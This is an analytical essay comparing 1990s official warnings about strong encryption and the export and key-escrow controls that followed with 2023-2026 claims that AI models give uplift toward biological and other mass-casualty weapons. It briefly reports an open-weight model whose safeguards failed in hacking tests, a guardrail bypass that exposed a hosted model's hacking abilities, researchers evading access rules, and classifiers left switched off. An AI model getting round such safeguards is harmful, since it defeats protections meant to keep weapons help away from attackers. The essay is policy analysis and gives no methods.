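# The harms governments claimed for strong encryption in the 1990s and the weapons risks claimed for AI models

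## Encryption, AI models and the controls proposed for each

In the 1990s the FBI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and several foreign governments argued that strong encryption would hide terrorists, drug traffickers and child abusers from the police. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, also expected to lose much of what it could read. Since 2023 a number of AI developers, evaluators and officials have argued that capable AI models could help people acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons able to kill very many people. Most of these claims concern biological weapons. Nearly everyone who uses either technology uses it harmlessly. In both cases the US government used export controls, which require a licence before a product, software or technical data may leave the country.

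### What a key does

Encryption scrambles data using a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a number, called a key. Anyone who has the key can unscramble the data. If the algorithm is well designed, someone without the key can do little except try one key after another, so the key's length determines how long an attack takes. Computers write a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. Going from 40 bits to 56 makes the search 65,536 times as long.

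The best-known system of the period was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 with a 56-bit key. IBM had submitted a 128-bit design but shortened the key because the NSA insisted, according to *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999), a history by a lawyer at a privacy group that opposed the controls. In January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, cracked a DES message in 21 hours using a $300,000 machine and a network of computers on the internet. The table scales that time to other key lengths by the number of possible keys.

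| Key length | Possible keys | Search time at the speed of the 1999 attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 second |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | 21 hours |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^19 years |

Attackers could break the shortest keys without special equipment. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* (1998), an article by two former federal prosecutors, cites an estimate by Netscape's chief scientist that breaking a 40-bit key would take a few hours and breaking a 128-bit key would take a "trillion trillion years". In this debate, strong encryption means 128-bit encryption, which nobody without the key can break in any practical time. Much of the dispute in the 1990s was about which key lengths American companies could sell abroad.

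### Licences, Clipper and key recovery

Export licences were the oldest of the controls. Until late 1996 the US State Department kept encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits on the Munitions List, so exporters had to apply for a licence as they would for machine guns or tanks. The NSA had a large say in whether the licence was granted. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but companies were reluctant to build a separate, weaker version for export, so the rules also limited what Americans could buy.

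The rules worked badly for software. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook called *Applied Cryptography* but then refused to let him export a disk with the electronic version. In 1991 the activist Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, and one of its users put it on the internet. A federal prosecutor investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charges in January 1996, by which time people all over the world had the program.

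In April 1993 President Clinton approved a different approach, the Clipper chip. Manufacturers would build the chip into telephones and other devices to encrypt calls with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold part of the chip's key, and police and intelligence agencies could ask for both parts. The plan was a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key so that the state can obtain it with legal authority.

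Clipper was voluntary, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make it the standard, and the Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper-equipped phone scramblers from AT&T. When the government asked for public comments, over 300 companies, associations and individuals replied, and by Banisar's count only two supported the plan. The White House still adopted the standard in February 1994. Outside the Justice Department's order, AT&T sold only a handful of the scramblers.

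The administration then tried software. Vice President Al Gore set out the idea in a letter of April 1994 and announced it as policy in July 1996. Industry would write the programs, and a private "trusted party" would hold the keys instead of a government agency. Officials increasingly called this key recovery, since a user who had lost a key could also get it back. Companies that took part could export more easily. In late 1996 Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Manufacturers could then export encryption of up to 56 bits without key recovery if they filed a plan to develop products that had it.

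None of this was a domestic ban, though the FBI wanted something close to one. In 1993 the National Security Council rejected a ban as politically unfeasible. In September 1997 two House committees approved amendments that would have outlawed encryption without government approval, but the bill later died.

Other governments were divided over the American position. France and the United Kingdom backed it in negotiations at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, while Japan and the Scandinavian countries opposed it. The OECD's non-binding guidelines of March 1997 left governments free to restrict encryption but called for them to take privacy into account, and did not endorse compulsory escrow. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military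 uses, agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits. They refused to give key-recovery products the special treatment that some members wanted, and the new controls did not cover downloads. France gave up its restrictive policy in January 1999.

Governments soon relaxed the controls. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) recounts that the European Union abolished export controls on encryption between its members in 2000, and that the Clinton administration followed with a similar relaxation for those countries and several other Western ones. Some licensing rules survive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the usual explanation: academics published the methods, programmers shared the code, industry lobbied, and a licence is a weak barrier around something that anyone can copy for almost nothing. The two sides of the argument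 largely agreed on this point. The former prosecutors who wrote for the Federalist Society took the FBI's worries seriously but still concluded that the policy would soon stop only the "cheapest and dumbest" criminals.

### Hosted models, open weights and uplift

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets by training it on text and other data. Frontier models are the largest and most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Training one is expensive, but the result is a set of files, and how much anyone can control a model depends mostly on who has those files.

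With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. Because every exchange passes through the developer's system, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, run filters over questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, limit who gets an account and close accounts. These measures are the model's safeguards.

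An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the model's files. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it privately, without outside filters or logs, and can alter it, for instance through further training that weakens its refusals. The developer cannot withdraw the published copies. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released such a model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government evaluators tested it for hacking and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The test did not cover weapons, but refusals have to block harmful requests in both fields.

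The argument about weapons depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other means available, usually the internet. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is five percentage points. A model may give accurate facts about a dangerous virus and still provide no uplift, if a search engine supplies the same facts as quickly. Uplift may also vary from person to person, since a trained biologist and a beginner need different kinds of help.

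### Controls on AI models at the end of 2026

The controls that most users encounter are set by developers. Besides using refusals and filters, some developers now offer their models in tiers. In the summer of 2026, only approved American institutions could use Anthropic's Mythos model, while the public could use a related model, Fable, with tighter guardrails. Anthropic kept this division in the versions it released that November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model. The public gets it as Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use it as Mythos.

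In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule requiring export licences for the weights of certain advanced AI models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but exempted open-weight models, whose developers had published the weights. Companies had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce it.

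The rule was still legally in effect a year after that announcement, though many accounts treat the announcement as its end. GAO, the audit office of Congress, confirmed the rule's status in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the export classification for model weights altogether, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

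The same document tightened the controls on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited, among other reasons, the danger that foreign actors would use AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction". The weapons argument is therefore currently used to justify export licences for the hardware, but there is no standing licence requirement for the models. Officials in the 1990s could not control encryption through specialised hardware, because it ran on any personal computer.

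Commerce licensed models directly for a few weeks in 2026. On 12 June it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented, though under the encryption rules an export could already take place inside the country. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and users abroad got Fable back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since withdrawn the requirement entirely, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

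By most reports, the trigger was a way around the guardrails that exposed hacking abilities, so the episode provides little evidence about biological weapons. It does show a limit of the encryption precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to the encryption software of the 1990s, and that comparison is close because a licence cannot bring back files that have already been released. Access to a hosted model, however, can be withdrawn after release. The US government could not retrieve Pretty Good Privacy, but one letter was enough to take Fable away from its users worldwide.

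The remaining American measures are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for the government to review frontier models. More than three months later the framework was still confidential, which was the main complaint in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police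 yourselves".

The companies first agreed to dates for the accord in December. Each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dated commitments cover model safety in general and do not mention weapons.

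Whether controls of this kind are too weak or stricter than the danger warrants depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. The harms may differ in kind, if the evidence bears this out, because drug traffickers who encrypt their phones are hiding something they could already do, while a novice with a good enough model might manage something that was out of reach before. They may also differ in scale, since an epidemic can kill far more people than any crime the FBI had in mind. Or they may differ mainly in how people describe them, with both sets of warnings resting on much the same sort of evidence, a few cases and a plausible mechanism, and larger numbers attached to the warnings about AI.

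## What officials and AI developers said would happen

Warnings to a legislature help show whom the speakers wanted legislators to fear, how sure they claimed to be and what they were asking for, but they are weak evidence that the harm will come. In the 1990s, most public warnings about encryption came from the FBI. Since 2023, much of the warning about weapons risks from AI models has come from the companies that build them.

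The FBI's best-known phrase for its problem is "going dark", which means losing access to communications and data that the bureau has legal authority to read. The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, used it before Congress in February 2011, and James Comey, then the director, made it widely known in a speech in October 2014. The officials whose testimony follows spoke earlier and did not use the phrase.

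### Drug lords, spies and terrorists

Louis Freeh, who ran the FBI from 1993 to 2001, repeatedly raised encryption at hearings in the spring of 1995. The journalist Brock Meeks collected his remarks in *Encrypt At Your Own Risk* (Meeks, 1995), an openly hostile article. On 30 March Freeh told a House subcommittee that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones "with impunity", knowing that the police could not listen in. On 19 April a bomb at a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, including 19 children. Eight days later Freeh told senators that the FBI should not tolerate groups that would kill "America's kids", and named encryption among the problems to resolve. On 3 May he said that the country would have no effective strategy against terrorism until it solved the problem of encryption.

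Meeks quotes no remarks linking the Oklahoma City bombers to encryption. He accused Freeh of using the bombing as a "news hook", and the dates partly support the charge. Freeh had the argument ready almost three weeks before the attack and emphasised terrorism more afterwards, though the April hearing was about terrorism. On 11 May he asked for a "trap door and key under some judge's authority".

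In his July 1996 statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (Freeh, 1996), Freeh called encryption that the police could unlock "socially-responsible" and presented key escrow as the only solution. On 9 July 1997, he gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the statement *Encryption* (Freeh, 1997), which Pressman (1997), reporting for Reuters, called his "sternest warning yet".

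Freeh told the committee that police forces agreed unanimously that widespread use of encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He said it would let drug lords, spies, terrorists and violent gangs discuss their crimes with impunity. He expressed no doubt about these predictions, and said that dangerous criminals would use such encryption "without question". But "ultimately" sets no date, so no one could say by any given year that the forecast had failed.

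Freeh also insisted that the harm had already begun. He listed four investigations involving encryption, including that of the spy Aldrich Ames, and gave some small counts, such as 12 occasions in 1996 when encryption had frustrated court-approved surveillance. In his most vivid examples, surveillance had enabled the FBI to stop a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels, and to stop two men who meant to kidnap and kill a boy. He did not say that anyone in these two cases had used encryption. The cases showed the value of surveillance, and he left the committee to infer the harm of losing it.

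He used simpler comparisons for the wider public, asking whether Americans would allow a car with features that let it outrun the police, or a house that firefighters could not enter. He also appealed to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and read it as a balance that also preserves reasonable ones. He argued that a judge can still sign a warrant, but that it is of little use to police who find only scrambled data.

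Freeh called strong encryption essential and said that nobody in law enforcement disputed this. He also admitted that key recovery would not stop every criminal from using something else. But he argued, most fully in 1996, that criminals have to communicate with banks and other legitimate organisations as well as with each other. If nearly everyone used escrowed products, and other products could not exchange messages with them, most criminals would end up using escrowed products too. Meeks reports a blunter version of the FBI's reasoning, that criminals would buy phones with the Clipper chip because "criminals are stupid". Neither version works well for terrorists, because members of a cell need secrecy mainly among themselves and can install whatever software they like. Freeh's argument also assumed near-universal adoption, and hardly anyone had bought the Clipper phones.

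In September 1997 Freeh presented much the same text to the House intelligence committee, under the title *The Impact of Encryption on Public Safety* (Freeh, 1997). He repeated the counts he had given in July, but now asked for "immediate" rather than "timely" decryption.

### A milder case from the Justice Department

Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, was less dramatic. In *Privacy in a Digital Age* (Litt, 1998), testimony to a Senate subcommittee that March, he called unbreakable encryption a "tremendous potential threat". He concentrated on stored records, while Freeh had talked mostly about intercepted calls. As a prosecutor, Litt had worked on cases in which the police seized drug dealers' "little black books" and used them to find other members of the ring. The police would not be able to read the same names if a dealer kept them in an encrypted electronic organiser.

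Litt also explained why the police could not try every key. He gave the example of a message encrypted with a 56-bit key, which had taken 14,000 computers more than four months to decrypt. Ten months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation cracked such a message in less than a day, but his argument still held because longer, 128-bit keys were already becoming common.

An industry representative told one of Litt's colleagues that cars also make trouble for the police and nobody bans them. Litt replied that legislatures had regulated cars heavily, with seat belts, speed limits and number plates. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a vehicle identification number led the FBI to the office where Timothy McVeigh rented his truck. Litt admitted that the analogy was imperfect. It fails at an important point, because a number plate only identifies a vehicle, whereas a recovered key exposes the content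 of a conversation.

Litt contradicted Freeh on the remedy. In July 1997 Freeh had told senators that a voluntary approach would do the public too much harm. Eight months later Litt said that the administration wanted a voluntary solution, that key recovery was only one of several possible methods and that nobody was seeking a mandate. But the subcommittee had asked about a mandate, and Litt argued that a well-drafted one could be constitutional. He said that the police would still need a warrant to read anything, and that a user who deposited a key in advance would not be testifying against himself. He also argued that encrypted text was not protected speech because nobody can understand it.

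Both officials said foreign governments shared their fears. According to Freeh's 1996 statement, several close allies had objected when Washington considered allowing stronger encryption exports, because they expected a flood of unbreakable products to reach criminals and terrorists in Europe. He did not name these allies, though he listed France, Russia and Israel as countries that had recently restricted encryption at home. In *Encryption and H.R. 695* (Litt, 1997), Litt told a House subcommittee in September 1997 that a consensus for key recovery was emerging "throughout much of the world". Some governments did agree with the United States, but "consensus" was an exaggeration, since the OECD had declined to endorse compulsory escrow six months earlier.

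### A forecast with a date

The chief executive of Anthropic testified to senators on 25 July 2023. Most of *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) concerns what he called medium-term risks, which AI would bring within two to three years. The gravest, he thought, was that people would misuse AI systems to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology.

Amodei said that some stages of making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had tested whether AI models could supply that knowledge, and found that the models could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He then extrapolated from three trends. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about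 twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, those rates give growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. If that growth continued, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

The last step is the weakest, because growth in computing is not evidence of how much computing it takes to close a particular gap in laboratory knowledge. Amodei's wording is also more cautious than Freeh's. He spoke of what models "may" do and "could" enable, attached a condition, and gave a period after which others could check his claim. He was less restrained in his summary for the senators, where he called the prospect "a grave threat to U.S. national security", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

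Amodei described the study's findings only in outline, so the senators could not judge it from his testimony. He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one, and said that the officials and researchers who had already had one found the results "disquieting". He asked for tighter control over chips, chip-making equipment and trained models; compulsory safety tests before release; and public money for the science of testing. Like Freeh, he used an analogy with cars, and he added aeroplanes, but his point was that these machines can kill people if someone builds them badly or misuses them, whereas Freeh's was that a car can help a criminal get away.

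He also conceded that careful companies could not solve the problem alone, because others could build a model from scratch, steal one or adapt an open one. He acknowledged that strict testing might slow AI development substantially, and told the senators that this might be necessary.

### From "cannot rule out" to "low"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include filters, called classifiers, that block help with making biological weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described the step as a precaution in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would make it easier for people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

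Freeh had said that harm would follow, whereas Anthropic said only that it could not rule harm out. Fairly weak evidence is enough for a decision made on that basis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reports a trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by somewhat less than Anthropic's listed threshold for ASL-3, but the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

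In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. The company treated the agent as highly capable in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In the 2025 article, Anthropic noted that terrorists had quickly adopted encrypted communications, cryptocurrency and social media, and predicted that they would do the same with AI. But it said a sufficiently advanced model would differ from those technologies because it could act as an assistant, sorting good information from bad and helping when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Anthropic also acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the danger was.

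Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was more specific about possible attackers. Individuals or small groups with modest resources might use a known biological or chemical agent for mass murder, and better-resourced teams with expert help might create a new one. The company had set aside nuclear and radiological weapons for the time being, reasoning that attackers there are limited mainly by access to materials. Amodei's 2023 warning had included nuclear technology.

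Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", but acknowledged significant uncertainty. It did not know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge (the practical skill people learn by doing), and its testers had to use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

Amodei's tone was very different in an essay from early 2026. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* quotes his warning of "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties possibly in the millions. The two statements may both be right, because Anthropic's rating covered what its existing models added with their safeguards in place, and later models or less careful developers could still pose a serious risk. But the essay and the report give very different impressions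 of the company's view when read separately.

Anthropic discovered that for eleven months its biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. Staff who read the suspicious exchanges found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that it was now more likely to have missed other similar gaps. In August 2026 it put the weapons risk at "low" and revised its February rating to match, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported.

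*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's models for work that could support biological weapons. Several had links to state or military research. Anthropic was worried that researchers connected with hostile states kept getting around its access rules. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or present the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. It also wrote that it could no longer say, as it had of its 2025 models, that its models were well below the level at which they could help an expert with dangerous research. It proposed filtering the most dangerous content, giving vetted users access to advanced biology, and storing enough data to detect misuse.

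The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. Anthropic did not announce that the forecast had come true, and its February rating of "very low" was much milder than the language of 2023. That does not show the forecast was false, because Amodei had made it conditional on the absence of safeguards, and Anthropic had since added them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also acknowledged in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to some of the attackers it worries about.

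The US Commerce Department also used the argument in the rule that repealed the licence requirement for model weights and tightened controls on chips.

| | Encryption, 1995–1998 | AI and weapons, 2023–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who speaks? | The FBI's director and Justice Department officials | Mainly AI companies, above all Anthropic; also some outside researchers and the US Commerce Department |
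| Whom do they fear? | Drug traffickers, terrorists, spies, kidnappers, gangs and people who trade images of child abuse | At first, unskilled people who want to kill on a large scale; by 2026, also expert teams and scientists working for hostile states |
| How certain are they? | Encryption "will devastate" police work and has begun to do harm; no date for the worst | "A substantial risk" within two to three years (2023); "very low but not negligible" (February 2026); "low" (August 2026) |
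| What proof do they offer? | Individual cases, small counts and past successes of wiretapping | Extrapolation, the developers' own tests and trials, and cases of suspicious use with the details withheld |
| What remedy do they ask for? | A way for the police to unlock messages with legal authority | Tests before release, blocked answers, vetted users, stored data and controls on chips |

### What the speakers stood to gain

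The FBI wanted to keep its power to wiretap. Freeh had already persuaded Congress in 1994 to make digital telephone networks accessible to wiretaps, at a cost to taxpayers that Meeks put at $500 million, and unbreakable encryption threatened to make that access useless. The NSA, which stood to lose foreign intelligence, mostly left the public argument to others. Companies selling encryption opposed American restrictions and, according to Pressman, told Congress that these would simply boost foreign competitors' sales. Both the officials who warned legislators of the danger and the companies that played it down therefore had a stake in the outcome.

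With AI, the warnings come from companies that sell the technology. In 2023, Amodei explained why someone who believed the warnings would still build such systems. He gave three reasons, each of which is also a reason for Anthropic to stay in business: the benefits would be enormous, adversaries would otherwise take the lead, and a company has to work with the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe.

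A warning about weapons can help the company more directly. A drug company may reasonably conclude that a model nearly good enough to help with a biological weapon is good enough for drug research. Compulsory tests cost a large developer proportionally less than a small one, and they are especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model that later fails. The safeguards have also become part of how Anthropic sells its models, since they are the difference between Fable and Mythos in its *System Card* (2026) for the September releases. The misuse report appeared that same month, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as WDBO (2026) noted. Two days before the report, an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation, saying that AI companies were not acting responsibly.

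The remedy in that report would also give Anthropic more information about its customers. Some suspicious users had reached its models through services that keep no record of conversations, so the company argued for keeping some data. This resembles key escrow in that someone other than the user can read the content, but Freeh wanted that to be a police officer with a warrant, while Anthropic decides for itself when to look.

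Warnings also work against the company's interests in some ways. Filters turn away legitimate biologists, and Amodei told senators that a slowdown of the whole industry might be necessary. People outside the companies also warn of the risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey of the research organisation RAND argue that developers' safety assessments are too reassuring because they assume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop most attackers. Neither RAND nor its researchers sell AI models. Freeh had the support of national associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors, but their members wanted the same access that he did.

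### The charge of scaremongering

Opponents of the FBI mocked its choice of villains. Timothy May, an engineer and privacy activist, popularised the phrase "the Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" for the drug dealers, money launderers, terrorists and paedophiles whom officials would invoke to discredit encryption. The phrase fits Freeh's 1997 testimony fairly well, since three of the four appear in it. It is a good criticism of his choice of examples, because he named people no senator would defend while asking for a rule that would apply to everyone. But it is irrelevant to whether drug dealers or paedophiles were using encryption.

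Phil Karn, the engineer who had fought the State Department over the textbook disk, wrote to a House subcommittee that the government's witnesses had made numerous inaccurate or misleading statements (*Additional Comments of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, 1997). One, he said, was that the country still needed a system for managing encryption keys, when civilians already had a thriving one.

Freeh told critics that he wanted tools and "not new authorities". That was half right, since the police would still have needed legal authority to read a message under key escrow. But a compulsory scheme would, for the first time, have required ordinary people to leave a copy of a key with a third party in case the police ever wanted it.

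Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, mentions accusations that AI companies generate panic to advertise how powerful their models are. Combs also quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify what Anthropic says. The complaint is fair about the five biological cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the biological agents, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger, so outsiders have to take its word for what happened. Freeh's evidence was thin too, but anyone could check the case of Aldrich Ames, who had been convicted in open court.

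Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its "aim is not alarmism" and described the weapons risk from AI models as improbable, but enormous in impact if it happened. It also cited trials comparing people who used its model with people who used only the internet. These trials are better evidence than an anecdote, although the company ran them itself.

Other critics think Anthropic is too reassuring. In its August report, Anthropic called a catastrophe from newly designed weapons highly unlikely because someone would have to attempt such a weapon, succeed in making it, and then use it or let it escape. The blogger Zvi (2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, by Anthropic's own account, someone is probably already attempting it, and that dangerous agents have escaped by accident before.

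Anthropic had also changed the point at which its policy on new weapons calls for stronger measures. The old threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" attackers. The new one, according to The Next Web, applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company judged that its models did not meet the new threshold. If Anthropic had only wanted to advertise its models' power, it could have announced that they had crossed the old one. But crossing it would have brought new obligations, which a company that sells its models also has a reason to avoid.

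## How each kind of harm is supposed to come about

A warning about encryption or AI describes a chain of events, and the harm follows only if every event in the chain happens. The relevant measure is marginal harm, which is the harm that occurs with a technology minus the harm that would have occurred without it. For example, a drug dealer who encrypts a phone call adds nothing to the harm of the drug trade if the police were never going to tap that phone.

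The FBI and the NSA mostly warned of concealment harms, which occur when investigators cannot see what people are doing with means they already have. AI companies mostly warn of capability harms, in which people become able to do something they could not do before. Both kinds of harm depend on a chain of events, and the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated given that the earlier steps have happened.

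### Crimes that a wiretap would have stopped

In the FBI's account, people plan a crime, and the police suspect them and get legal authority for a wiretap or a search. What the suspects said or wrote would have revealed enough to prevent the crime. Encryption keeps the police from reading it in time, and no other evidence serves instead. If people plan N serious crimes a year and each does harm h on average, then:

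marginal harm = N × w × r × e × s × h

- w is the share of planned crimes in which the police would have a tap or search in place.
- r is the share of those crimes that the police could have stopped if they had been able to read everything.
- e is the share of those in which encryption blocks the reading until it is too late.
- s is the share of those in which no other source of evidence works.

The period's fullest public treatment of these links is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a 16-member committee convened under the US National Academy of Sciences. Its third chapter, *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, gives reasons to think that w was small. Federal and state courts together authorised only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year. A tap cost $57,000 on average, about half an agent's working year, and the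 law required investigators to exhaust other methods first. That requirement also raises s, because the easier methods have usually failed by the time the police ask for a tap.

Critics of the FBI pointed out that none of these orders in 1988 concerned arson, explosives or weapons. Most such orders concerned drugs and gambling. This counts against Freeh's emphasis on bombs, but not decisively, because the government obtains about 500 more orders a year under a separate law to watch suspected foreign agents, and nearly all the details are secret. The FBI also told the committee about the El Rukn gang in Chicago, which planned to shoot down an airliner over the United States on behalf of Libya. The FBI said wiretaps prevented the attack.

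A wiretap can fail even when nothing is encrypted. In a case that the committee took from a press report, the FBI was listening to police officers who were allegedly guarding a drug shipment. It overheard their chief in what it believes was a plot to murder someone who had complained of police brutality. The agents could not understand the chief's slang in time to prevent the murder, which is a failure of r in the formula.

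Encrypted files may have been a bigger problem for the police than encrypted calls. Investigators seized records far more often than they tapped phones, and a criminal can encrypt a file alone, whereas an encrypted call requires a partner with matching equipment. But the police usually have days or weeks to find the key to a file, and only minutes to decrypt a call about a crime due within the hour. Reading a file also often comes too late to prevent the crime, though it can help convict the offender and prevent later ones.

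The police could turn to informants or hidden microphones, but defence lawyers attack informants' honesty, and an agent has to take a risk to plant a microphone. Australia's Walsh review of 1996, in its chapter *The Direction and Impact of Encryption*, predicted that agencies would rely more on human sources if they lost their intercepts. It expected this to involve long preparation, considerable expense, and high operational and political risk. These are good reasons to put s well above zero, but Freeh's talk of criminals acting "with impunity" in effect put it at one.

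### Warnings that never arrive

Signals intelligence is gathered by intercepting foreign communications and other electronic signals. It covers far more traffic than police wiretaps do, under fewer legal limits. In the NSA's version of the chain of events, a foreign government or armed group prepares something dangerous and communicates about it. The NSA would have intercepted and understood the messages if they had not been encrypted. No satellite or human agent supplies the warning instead, so a government that could have averted the harm does not know it is coming.

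marginal harm = N × i × e × s × a × h

N is now the number of dangerous foreign actions in a year, and i is the share that the NSA would have detected in time without encryption. As before, e is the share that encryption hides, and s is the share in which no other source gives warning. The new factor, a, is the share in which a government would have averted the harm if warned.

In July 1997 the NSA's deputy director, Crowell (1997), told a House committee that a bill to relax encryption controls would "directly threaten national security". Two years later the next deputy director, McNamara (1999), explained the reasoning more fully in *Statement for the Record*. McNamara argued that many adversaries still sent messages unencrypted, and that lifting export controls at once would speed up their move to encryption. "Intelligence is perishable", McNamara said, so a message that takes too long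 to decrypt may be no more useful than one that nobody can read. The agency would also lose its chance to review products before export, from which it learned who was buying what.

McNamara's historical example was the Battle of Midway in 1942, when the United States knew the Japanese navy's plans because it had broken the navy's code. Midway is good evidence that a warning can be very valuable, but this one depended on the code being breakable. The same effort would have produced nothing against properly designed 128-bit encryption.

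Even weak encryption hinders an eavesdropper if enough people use it. *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information* illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose one message in 1,000 is interesting, intercepting a message costs X, and decrypting one costs Y. If only the interesting message is encrypted, obtaining it costs 1,000X + Y. If everyone encrypts everything, the eavesdropper has to decrypt all 1,000 messages to find the interesting one, which costs 1,000X + 1,000Y. The cost of decryption rises a thousandfold even though nobody uses a longer key. Millions of harmless users therefore help hide the few the NSA is looking for, which helps explain why the agency worried about mass-market software.

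By the end of the decade, intelligence officials were describing real losses. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised Washington, and an expert quoted in *The Intelligence Gap* (Hersh, 1999) linked the failure to the encrypted satellite messages that India's weapons establishment had begun to send. An American official said North Korea had bought encrypted mobile phones and moved its military traffic from radio to fibre-optic cable.

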